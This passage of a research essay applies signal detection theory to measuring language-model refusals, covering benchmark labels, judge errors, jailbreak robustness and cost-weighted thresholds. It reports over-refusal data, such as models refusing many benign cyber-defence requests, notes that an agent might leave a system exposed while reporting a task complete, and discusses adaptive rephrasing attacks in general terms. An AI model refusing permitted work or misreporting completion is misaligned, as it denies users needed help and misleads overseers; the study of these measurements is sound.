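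Results from either kind of set are valid for its own prompts, but it is a mistake to apply them to a different group. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, warn that a test developed where disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. By analogy, a chat model would refuse a smaller share of benign requests from ordinary users than of those in a borderline set, but it might also miss more of the users' harmful requests if these are milder than the ones in the test.

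The effect can change how models rank as well as their scores. Cui and colleagues published refusal rates for both the hard subset and the full set of 80,000 harmless prompts. The author calculated d′ with the toxic prompts as the harmful set in both columns.

| | Toxic prompts accepted | Hard subset refused | Full set refused | d′, hard subset | d′, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.9% | 91.0% | 9.0% | 0.73 | 3.42 |
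| Llama-2-70b | 0.3% | 96.0% | 13.9% | 1.00 | 3.83 |
| Llama-3-8b | 5.0% | 69.3% | 6.8% | 1.14 | 3.14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 37.9% | 12.7% | 0.9% | 1.45 | 2.67 |
| Mistral Large | 27.2% | 9.7% | 1.4% | 1.91 | 2.80 |

The two worst models on the hard subset are the two best on the full set. Claude 3 Opus and Llama-2-70b were among the models whose refusals decided which prompts entered the hard subset, so it collects their mistakes in particular. Cui and colleagues themselves recommend the full set as a guide to normal use. (They counted refusals by keyword on the full set and with GPT-4 on the hard one. When they ran both methods on samples from six models, the refusal rates differed by less than 2.5 points for five of the models and by 5.5 points for an older version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.)

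The choice of harmful requests can also determine whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school maths and found that the fine-tuned model was clearly safer than the base model on SORRY-Bench, but less safe on 500 requests they had selected as unambiguously harmful.

### How good are the labels?

XSTest's labels are easy to defend because its prompts are meant to be obviously safe or unsafe, but its coverage is limited. Every prompt is a single English question, and a handful of prompts can determine a model's score. For example, GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts, and 13 of those asked for private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues stress that XSTest can reveal specific weaknesses in a model but can't show that it is strong in general.

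Cui and colleagues used 100 prompts to check the vote that decided OR-Bench's labels. The vote approved 16% of the toxic prompts and rejected 4% of the safe ones. Assuming that 10% of the prompts were toxic before the vote, they estimate that 1.8% of the approved prompts are toxic. The check is weaker than it looks, because the "true" label was the majority among three hired workers, one of the paper's authors and the vote itself.

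Even if toxic prompts do make up 1.8% of the full set, their share of the hard subset is probably larger, since models refuse toxic prompts more often than safe ones. If 90% of the toxic prompts but only 3% of the safe ones were refused by at least three of the selecting models, toxic prompts would make up about 35% of the hard subset (author's calculation).

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ORFuzz*, asked 20 volunteers to rate a tenth of the prompts in several test sets. On average, 17% of volunteers considered a safe XSTest prompt toxic, compared with 53% for OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts and 86% for its toxic ones (counting "not sure" as half). A majority judged about half of the hard prompts toxic. The volunteers were almost evenly split on a third of the hard prompts, as they were on a request for help making a replica university degree as a prop.

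This doesn't necessarily mean that half of the labels are wrong, because the volunteers judged whether the request was toxic, whereas Cui and colleagues define over-refusal as declining when a safe and plausible answer exists. A shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods might be judged toxic and still have a safe, plausible answer. The models' behaviour also suggests that the disputed prompts are milder than the toxic ones. After plain fine-tuning, Llama refused 64% of a sample of toxic prompts. If half of the hard prompts were equally harmful, it should have refused at least 32% of the hard set, but it refused 11%.

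Wrong labels lower the scores of good detectors more than those of weaker ones. In the invented examples, Models A and C have d′ values of 2.56 and 3.29. If a fifth of the test prompts labeled benign are really harmful, the models refuse those prompts at their usual hit rates, and the test counts these as false refusals. Model A's measured d′ falls to 1.92 and Model C's to 2.38, so the gap shrinks from 0.73 to 0.46.

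Harmful sets also contain doubtful items. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) started with 390 SORRY-Bench requests and kept only 296 as clearly harmful. Of the rest, 29 were dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes), 33 broke a usage policy without being clearly harmful, and 32 were not harmful. A test on the whole set would count answers to those last 32 requests as misses, even though a model does nothing wrong by answering them.

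More careful labelling helps, but raters still disagree. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, collected human labels for 1,275 prompts that automatic classifiers found difficult. The new labels matched the original dataset's on 72% of the prompts. Where more than one person labelled a prompt, agreement was moderate (Cohen's κ of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With equal numbers of harmful and safe labels, that would mean agreeing about 78% of the time. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that such disagreement is partly systematic. For example, raters of different political affiliations and ethnicities gave different weight to harm to children. A majority vote therefore depends on who the raters are, and a different group could produce a different d′ from the same answers.

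### Requests whose harm depends on who asks

Some disagreements would remain even if all raters shared the same values, because the text of a request doesn't show whether the person asking is honest. One of the examples that Cui and colleagues gave their prompt-writing model turns a question about breaking into a house into a plea from someone who has lost their keys, and they treat the result as harmless. *Blind Refusal* (2026) instead tests whether someone could use dangerous knowledge from a helpful answer to do harm in a completely different setting. Instructions for defeating a lock would count as dual-use under that test, even if the person asking was honest.

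The first approach classifies a request by its most plausible asker, and the second classifies it by the answer. Both are reasonable, but they put the same request in different classes, so a model can't satisfy both labels.

Harmful and benign requests with identical wording also limit what any detector can achieve. Suppose that 10% of harmful requests are worded identically to 10% of benign ones, and that a model classifies all other requests correctly. If it answers all the shared requests, it has a hit rate of 90% and no false refusals. If it refuses them all, it has a hit rate of 100% and a false-refusal rate of 10%. Youden's J is 0.90 under both policies and any in between. Further safety training can't raise it, although information about the user might.

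A test can put such requests in a separate class, as Weidener and colleagues did with their borderline protein requests. It then computes the hit rate only from clearly harmful requests and the false-refusal rate only from clearly benign ones. Refusals in the borderline class still show where the model starts refusing, but they need not count as errors. Similarly, the gap column in the first table places the hard prompts between XSTest's prompts and the toxic ones without assuming that every hard prompt is benign.

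### Attackers who choose their words

People who want a forbidden recipe can rephrase their request, put it in a story or try again later, and they will keep using whatever works. When attackers adapt like this, the model's refusals change which requests come next, so the evidence from harmful requests doesn't have the fixed distribution that detection theory assumes. A d′ measured on plainly worded requests may then indicate very little about how well the model resists such attackers.

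Kim and Kim's results support the objection. With or without the refusal sentence, all four of their models had a lower d′ on the sets that included disguised requests than on plainly worded ones. For Mistral, training that kept the refusal sentence gave a higher d′ than training without it on plain requests, but a lower d′ on the sets that included disguised ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado acknowledge that their tests, which use fixed requests, do not establish robustness to adaptive attacks.

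The best available reply is to include the attack in the test's definition. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and concluded that the success of attacks depends on what the attacker can do, how many attempts they get, which judge labels the answers and what defences are in place. They call for researchers to report results at numbers of attempts fixed in advance. In detection terms, the hit rate H becomes H_k, the share of harmful goals for which the model refuses all k attempts, and each combination of attack and k has its own d′. If Model C faced ten independent attempts per goal, its hit rate would fall from 95% to 60% and its d′ from 3.29 to 1.90. Real attempts are not independent, so H_k has to be measured directly rather than calculated from the single-attempt hit rate.

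*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* isolates the effect of an attack by testing each model on the same 296 harmful requests with and without added pressure. The judge saw only the original request and the model's answer. Any difference in the hit rate then comes from the pressure and not from a change of subject.

The benign set should also include disguised requests. If every disguised request in a test is harmful, a model can score well by refusing anything in disguise. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test, placing harmful phrases inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a sentence about making a bomb. The volunteers mostly considered these requests benign, but by their judgement Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused 87% of them and Mistral-7B 27%. Evaluations should therefore report both the hit rate on disguised harmful requests and the false-refusal rate on harmless requests in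 the same disguise. WildJailbreak, the source of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's safety examples, contains harmless prompts of this type.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A list of attacks covers only those that someone has thought of, so a high d′ on all of them can't establish that a model will resist the next one. But many claims about fine-tuning concern only a fixed set of requests, and a d′ for that set can help test them. One such claim is that training on banking questions makes a model more willing to answer a plain request for a poison.

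## Which answers count as a refusal

Every hit rate and false-refusal rate depends on a judge that sorts answers into two classes, and many answers fit neither. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted their answers into six categories, then merged five of them into "not a refusal". Merging the categories differently would have given different values of d′ for the same answers.

### Between refusing and complying

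In an example from Kim and Kim, a model asked how to shoot a goal in football apologises that it has no physical abilities, then offers some tips on shooting. They call this pseudo-compliance and count it as a refusal. In a contrasting example from Lee and colleagues, a fine-tuned Llama asked for a program that steals a company's data repeats the request and adds that it is highly illegal. This answer would not help anyone steal the data, but it contains none of the phrases their classifier uses to recognise a refusal.

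The table shows how common scoring rules treat four kinds of intermediate answer. A refusal label records whether the model declined, and a harm label records whether the answer was harmful.

| Answer | Harmful request, refusal label | Harmful request, harm label | Benign request, refusal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with only the safe part | Miss | Hit | Depends on the judge |
| Clarifying question | Miss | Hit | Not a refusal |
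| Safe alternative | Usually a miss | Hit | Depends on the judge |
| Incoherent text | Miss | Depends on the judge | Not a refusal |

The rules for scoring answers to harmless requests can conflict even within one paper. Shen and colleagues used two test sets of harmless prompts, each with its original scoring rule. On FalseReject, a safe partial answer counts as a success, while on XSTest a partial refusal counts as an error.

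Whether partial refusals count as refusals can change how two methods compare. *UpSafe°C* (2025), which presents a method for adjusting a model's safety, reports 30.1% full refusals and 9.7% partial ones on OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, compared with 39.9% and 1.0% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The two methods are practically equal if partial refusals count, at 39.8% and 40.9%, but the new method's refusal rate is almost ten points lower if they don't. The median partial refusal was 2,227 characters long and the median full refusal 48, so many of the partial ones may well have contained something useful.

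Human raters also find the intermediate cases harder. In *ALTSTEER*'s (2026) check on 100 harmful prompts, they agreed almost perfectly on which answers were refusals, but less on which offered a constructive explanation or alternative.

Incoherent text needs a separate check because a refusal judge would count it as compliance. *AnchorRep* (2026) therefore proposes a "benign garble rate", the share of harmless prompts that get gibberish. On harmful prompts, the judge would count gibberish as a successful attack, so *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) screens out answers in which one token makes up more than 40% of the text or fewer than 30% of the tokens are distinct.

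### Safe completion

Some developers now train models to give intermediate answers on purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused when asked for the same details more bluntly.

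Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. In a first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between three kinds of response: a direct answer, safe high-level guidance that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, two other models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h). The reward is their product:

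r = h · s

A seriously unsafe answer has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low h, so it earns little. An answer can get a high h by doing the task or by offering relevant alternatives, so a model can earn more by suggesting something safe than by only refusing.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether they were trained to give safe completions or to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. OpenAI had also revised its policy on illicit topics to permit more high-level answers, which could affect automatic scores based on that policy. The reviewers did not see the policy, so their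 ratings are better evidence than the automatic scores.

A refusal-based score can make a model look worse when it replaces refusals with safe answers. Suppose that Model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones, then learns to give safe general advice in response to half of the harmful requests it used to refuse. Its hit rate drops to 45% and its d′ drops from 2.56 to 1.16, although it does no more harm than before.

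Harm labels avoid this problem, but they can reward a model that doesn't distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. A model that gave every request the same vague advice would never do harm and never refuse, so it would get a perfect score on an evaluation that used harm labels for harmful requests and refusal labels for benign ones. Measuring helpfulness on benign requests would reveal the failure. Yuan and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 4, on which a bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice 2, partial help or a concrete alternative 3, and a full answer 4. An evaluation could count any response to a benign request that scores 1 or 2 as an error, whether or not the model refused.

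Safe completion also changes how harmful a miss is. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology questions as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Neither d′ nor the harmful-compliance rate reflects this difference, because both count every unsafe answer equally.

### When the two labels disagree

Fine-tuning can unintentionally produce intermediate answers. Lee and colleagues' refusal and safety labels conflicted in 9,653 cases. In 8,917 of them, the answer matched no refusal pattern, but the safety classifier Llama Guard rated it safe. In the other 736, the answer matched a refusal pattern, but Llama Guard rated it unsafe.

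These conflicts affect whether a safety-preserving method appears to work. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-13B on 100 harmful examples, it refused at most 2% of harmful requests, with or without about half of its layers frozen. But freezing reduced the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe from 89–95% to 23–63%, a benefit that counting refusals would miss. Across six models, freezing raised the share of answers that were safe without a recognisable refusal from 7% to 30%. Only one of those 535 answers was degenerate, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning.

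Measures of harmfulness and compliance can move in opposite directions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca and tested it after each pass through the data. The share of harmful answers fell from the first pass to the fifth, while the share of requests the model complied with generally rose. The two measures agreed better for larger models, perhaps because small models give more incoherent answers, which are harder to judge correctly.

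Incoherence caused a more serious problem after fine-tuning on ARC, whose science questions have single-letter answers. Some models then answered safety questions with a single letter too, and Llama Guard rated many of these answers unsafe. The share of Qwen-3-4B's answers rated harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after training on ARC, while training on maths problems lowered it to 8.5%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard misclassified lost capability as lost safety. The judge that Tian and colleagues used can make the opposite error, because it counts unusable answers as failed attacks, so a broken model would look safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, alongside safety scores.

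### The replay models with refusal labels

The earlier d′ values for the replay experiments used harm labels for toxic prompts and refusal labels for harmless ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also report WildGuard's refusal labels for 60 of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, so d′ can be calculated from refusal labels for both kinds of prompt. The table combines those rates with refusal rates on OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, averaged over the same three task orders. The author calculated d′ and c, and the last column repeats the earlier values from harm labels.

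| | Toxic refused | Benign refused | d′, refusal labels | c, refusal labels | d′, harm labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral**, base | 72% | 13.0% | 1.71 | 0.27 | 1.30 |
| Plain | 15% | 3.9% | 0.73 | 1.40 | 1.05 |
| DER | 70% | 18.1% | 1.44 | 0.19 | 1.23 |
| ER | 99% | 66.4% | 1.90 | −1.37 | 1.63 |
| DER++ | 94% | 60.5% | 1.29 | −0.91 | 1.09 |
| **Llama**, base | 97% | 72.4% | 1.29 | −1.24 | 1.14 |
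| Plain | 64% | 11.1% | 1.58 | 0.43 | 1.73 |
| DER | 98% | 74.9% | 1.38 | −1.36 | 1.22 |
| ER | 100% | 77.2% | – | – | 1.21 |
| DER++ | 95% | 72.3% | 1.05 | −1.12 | 1.08 |

With refusal labels, plain fine-tuning appears to have both raised Mistral's threshold for refusing and made it worse at distinguishing toxic prompts from harmless ones. Its d′ falls by 0.98, more than three standard errors, compared with only 0.25 with harm labels. A threshold shift alone could explain this larger drop only if the ROC line had a slope of about 2.5 on the z scale, which is well above the 1.4 that the harm labels implied and further from anything Cacioli measured.

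For Llama, d′ still rises, but by less than one standard error. If the line had a slope of 0.84, a threshold shift would explain the change. The result for ER on Mistral hardly changes. The base model's ROC curve predicts that Mistral would refuse 98% of toxic prompts at ER's false-refusal rate, and it refused 99%, so supervised replay again looks like a threshold shift.

The labels may disagree so much about Mistral because some answers are labelled as both refusals and harmful. For the base model, 72% of answers were labelled as refusals, and 43% were labelled as harmful in the main test on OR-Bench's toxic prompts. These add up to 115%, so if the 60 prompts are typical, at least 15% of the answers must have both labels. An answer that declines and then complies could easily get both. If fine-tuning mostly removed the declining part of such answers, refusals would drop sharply while harmful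 answers rose less, which is what happened. Another possible explanation is that the 60 prompts are unrepresentative. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado have published the individual answers with their labels, so anyone could check.

Refusal labels measure the same response to both kinds of prompt, so they are better for testing whether a threshold moved. Harm labels are better for estimating how much danger users face. These two questions have noticeably different answers for Mistral.

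### Three judges and 550 answers

Even judges meant to measure the same thing can disagree. Kim and Kim collected answers to 550 harmless prompts from one of their Llama models, which was trained to give reasons without a stock refusal sentence. Five graduate students labelled 110 answers each. Kim and Kim then compared these labels with those of WildGuard and two judges built on Llama-3.3-70B. One of the Llama judges had lenient instructions written for harmful requests, and the other had strict instructions that count pseudo-compliance as refusal.

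The agreement statistic κ and the overall refusal rates are enough to work out how often each judge was wrong. The author calculated the last two columns this way, treating the students' labels as correct.

| | κ with humans | XSTest refused | OKTest refused | Refusals caught | Other answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | – | 26% | 42% | – | – |
| Strict judge | 0.81 | 29% | 40% | 88% | 7% |
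| WildGuard | 0.60 | 21% | 32% | 64% | 7% |
| Lenient judge | 0.48 | 19% | 25% | 51% | 7% |

The judges wrongly flagged about the same share of answers as refusals, so they differed almost entirely in how many refusals they missed. The lenient judge missed half. Only one student read each answer, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be the students' mistakes.

This was also a hard test for a judge, because the model had learned to decline without using the usual phrases. WildGuard probably does better on models that open with an apology. A fine-tuning method that changes how a model words its refusals can therefore change the judge's error rate, and with it the measured d′, which can distort comparisons.

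### How judge errors shrink d′

Suppose that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones, for a d′ of 2.93. A judge catches 84% of refusals and wrongly flags 12% of other answers. The measured rates are then:

H = 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.05 = 80.4%

FA = 0.84 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.90 = 19.2%

These rates give a d′ of 1.73, which is 1.2 below the model's true d′ because of the judge's errors. Those errors also limit any model's measured d′ to 2.17, apart from sampling error, because even a perfect model would have a measured hit rate of 84% and a measured false-refusal rate of 12%.

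This judge lowers measured d′ the most for good models. The invented Models A and C have true d′ values of 2.56 and 3.29, but with this judge they score 1.60 and 1.87, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.73 to 0.26. Researchers would need far more prompts to detect the smaller gap, and might mistake a real improvement in discrimination for noise.

### Correcting the rates

If we know how often the judge is wrong, we can work backwards. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models as judges. Let θ be the true refusal rate, p the measured one, q₁ the share of refusals that the judge catches and q₀ the share of other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. The measured rate is a mixture of correct and mistaken flags:

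p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, q₁ is 0.84 and q₀ is 0.88, so the corrected hit rate is (0.804 − 0.12)/0.72 = 95%, and the corrected false-refusal rate is (0.192 − 0.12)/0.72 = 10%. Both rates need this correction before calculating d′. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals and warns that some reported improvements may come from judge errors instead of better models.

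The denominator is the judge's own Youden's J. If it is small, dividing by it magnifies any sampling error in p, q₀ and q₁, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. Too few human labels also make the corrected rate unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one estimate of q₀ depended on three labelled items, and three of the four rates corrected with it came out below zero.

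The correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the models or prompts under study. For example, WildGuard judged that Mistral after ER refused 99% of toxic prompts. Correcting that figure with WildGuard's error rates from Kim and Kim's test gives an impossible hit rate of 161% (author's calculation). A judge that caught only 64% of refusals, as WildGuard did in that test, could not have labelled 99% of Mistral's answers as refusals, so WildGuard must have been much more accurate on those answers than on Kim and Kim's.

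The safer course is to have people label a sample of answers from each model, separately for harmful and benign requests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an estimator called PPI++ that uses such a sample directly:

θ = Ȳ + λ(p_test − p_sample)

Here Ȳ is the refusal rate according to the human labels, p_sample is the judge's rate on the same answers and p_test is its rate on the full test. The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, and is close to zero if the judge's labels are only weakly correlated with the human ones. However, each new model needs its own human labels.

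### Choosing a judge

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, ask which statistic best identifies a good judge. They start from the same mixture formula. If the true refusal rates of two models differ by Δθ, the judge will on average report a difference of

Δp = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) · Δθ

The measured difference between two rates is therefore the true difference multiplied by the judge's J. With the judge in the example above, whose J is 0.72, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 7.2. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, the average of q₁ and q₀, which ranks judges exactly as J does. Kim and Kim's judges have balanced accuracies of about 0.91, 0.78 and 0.72, in the same order as their κ values (author's calculation).

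Choosing a judge by more familiar statistics can lead to the wrong choice when one class is rare. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, 8.3% of 1,000 answers broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other answers, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second had the higher plain accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, because most answers were harmless. But its J (the sum of the two rates minus 1) was 0.49 against 0.61, so it would preserve less of any difference between models. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy led to the judge that ranked models best in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1, which ignores correctly cleared answers.

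J depends on the threshold, which is a drawback when scoring a chat model but not when scoring a judge, because only the judge's actual yes-or-no labels distort the refusal rates. But two judges with the same J can distort d′ by different amounts. A judge that catches 73% of refusals and wrongly flags 1% of other answers also has a J of 0.72. For the model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones, it would give a d′ of 1.90 instead of the other judge's 1.73, because wrong flags distort d′ most when true refusals of benign requests are rare.

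## The cost of each error and how common harmful requests are

With accurate labels, a developer could measure both error rates reliably, but would still have to decide how many false refusals to accept to prevent one harmful answer. That depends on how much harm each error does and on how common harmful requests are among real users. The developer can't learn how common they are from a test set, because the people who built it chose the mix of prompts.

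### The best threshold

Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, C_m the cost of one harmful compliance and C_f the cost of one false refusal. The average cost per request is then

cost = p(1 − H)C_m + (1 − p)FA · C_f

Lowering the threshold slightly raises both H and FA. It pays as long as the harm prevented, p · C_m · ΔH, is greater than the cost of the extra false refusals, (1 − p) · C_f · ΔFA. At the best threshold the two are equal, so the slope of the ROC curve there is

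slope = [(1 − p)/p] × [C_f/C_m]

*Finding the Optimal Threshold* credits this rule to Metz. Medical researchers use it. For example, *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* applies it to choose cut-offs for a liver-stiffness test in six scenarios.

An ROC curve is steep on the left, where the model refuses little, and flat on the right. When harmful requests are rare or false refusals are serious, the best operating point is on the steep part of the curve, where the refusal threshold is high. If the evidence for harmful and harmless requests follows normal distributions with equal variance, the slope at criterion c is e^(d′c), so the best criterion is ln(best slope)/d′.

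Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and both errors are equally bad. The slope should then be 999, and for a model with Model A's d′ of 2.56, the best c is 2.69. The model would then refuse 8% of harmful requests and about one benign request in 29,000. Model A's actual threshold, with a c of 0 and a slope of 1, is best only if complying with one harmful request is as bad as 999 false refusals.

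The same reasoning applies to Youden's J, which is also highest where the slope is 1. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that picking a threshold by J implicitly assumes a miss is (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is 1 if half of all requests are harmful and 999 if one in 1,000 is. It's hard to see why a developer's view of the harm done by one dangerous answer should depend on how common harmful requests are.

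### A million requests

The table shows what the three invented models would do with a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Benign requests refused | 99,900 | 299,700 | 49,950 |
| Share of refusals that concern harmful requests | 0.9% | 0.3% | 1.9% |

Model B prevents 80 more harmful answers than Model A, at the price of 199,800 more false refusals. It is therefore the better choice only if one harmful compliance costs more than about 2,500 false refusals. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, the break-even figure is only 2.5. In general, it is

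break-even cost ratio = (ΔFA/ΔH) × (1 − p)/p

so it rises about tenfold each time harmful requests become ten times rarer.

Even for Model A, more than 99% of refused requests are harmless.

These figures also depend on the invented false-refusal rates, which are probably far too high for ordinary traffic. If Models A and B refused 0.1% and 0.3% of benign requests, the break-even ratio would be about 25. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 81.5% compliance with harmless requests, but those requests come from a safety suite organised around 15 categories of harm, so the figure, like results on OR-Bench's hard subset, is a poor guide to ordinary use.

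### Net benefit

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whom to treat. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed inferring the relative harm of the two errors from the probability of disease at which a patient would opt for treatment. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

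*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the link between the harm of each error and the decision threshold by considering a single patient. Treatment is worthwhile if the probability that the patient is sick times the benefit of treating a sick patient exceeds the probability that the patient is healthy times the harm of treating a healthy one. For a chat model, refusing a request corresponds to treating a patient. If complying with one harmful request is as bad as refusing 1,000 harmless ones, the model should refuse any request with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful.

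Net benefit combines the two errors at such an exchange rate:

net benefit = p · H − (1 − p) · FA · w

Here w is C_f/C_m. Net benefit is measured in correctly refused harmful requests, so a net benefit of 800 per million is worth as much as refusing 800 harmful requests with no false refusals. A model that never refuses has a net benefit of 0. The next table gives the net benefit per million requests, again assuming 1,000 are harmful.

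| False refusals that cost as much as one harmful compliance | Model A | Model B | Model C | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −99 | −2,017 | 451 | −8,990 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 680 | 900 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 880 | 920 | 940 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 890 | 950 | 945 | 900 |

At a ratio of 100, Models A and B are worse than never refusing. At 10,000, Model A is worse than refusing everything. Model C is the best of the three up to a ratio of about 8,300. Above that, Model B is better than Model C because it answers 30 fewer harmful requests.

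A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of exchange rates, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one. Plain accuracy fixes the exchange rate at one to one, so *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) treats it as a special case of net benefit.

### What a false refusal costs

There is more evidence on how often false refusals happen in important work than on how much harm they do. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024.

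The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, ranging from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis and 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, but none about analysing logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Students who said they had permission, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%).

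Campbell and colleagues counted all these requests as benign because of where they came from. But an attacker could have sent some of them, such as the request for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network.

The refusal counts come from matching stock phrases, and they include some answers that were only vague. In a check of 200 responses, phrase matching labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%. Campbell and colleagues infer that their published rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow for the overall rate. Phrase matching flagged only 12.2% of all conversations, so the sample must have contained a much higher share of flagged responses than the full dataset. The reported agreement implies that about 65% of flagged responses and 5% of unflagged ones were real refusals. Applied to the full dataset, these shares give an overall refusal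 rate of 12.3%, almost the same as the 12.2% flagged. The rates for system hardening and malware analysis would fall to about 31% and 26%, which are still high (author's calculation, assuming phrase matching has the same error rates in every category).

None of this measures how much harm a refusal does. Campbell and colleagues describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result. Some of the refusals probably only made a team try again. When the researchers removed statements about permission from the prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. An autonomous agent defending a network may not be able to rephrase a request, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could leave the system exposed while reporting the task complete.

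In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that some ways of refusing also make users feel shamed or provoked.

### Harms of different severity

A single value for C_m treats helping with a nerve agent and copying a song lyric as equally bad. Most safety tests do the same. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished levels of severity.

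Evaluators can set the costs of the two errors separately for each category of harm. Suppose that in each of two categories, 1% of requests are harmful and the model's d′ is 2.56. A harmful compliance is as bad as 10,000 false refusals in the first category and 20 in the second.

| | Severe category | Mild category |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio | 10,000 | 20 |
| Best c | −1.80 | 0.62 |
| Harmful requests refused | 99.9% | 74% |
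| Benign requests refused | 70% | 3% |

No single threshold would come close to suiting both categories. Better discrimination can also be valuable in the severe category. With Model C's d′ of 3.29, the best threshold would still stop 99.9% of harmful requests but refuse only 40% of benign ones.

How harmful an unsafe answer is depends on both the severity of the harm and its likelihood, since a user may never carry it out. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting severity by the likelihood that the threat becomes real. Yuan and colleagues used a similar severity scale for GPT-5's unsafe answers, in which an answer counts as negligible if its worst case is mild or if harm is extremely unlikely. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has raters judge the likelihood of harm for a particular user, since advice to take on a large debt is far more dangerous for someone with no income.

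Choosing the weights is still a judgement. Of the 36 tests that graded severity, only 14 gave a principled reason for their levels.

The comparison between two thresholds may also depend on the cost of the 80 harmful answers that only Model B prevents, rather than the average cost of a harmful answer. These 80 are probably milder than average if blatant requests produce the most evidence of harm. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found a pattern of this kind in four small models. They complied most often with requests for copyrighted material (45.9%) and responded most consistently to requests about self-harm. If the 80 answers are mostly milder, preventing each one justifies fewer false refusals than preventing a typical harmful answer.

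### Users who try again

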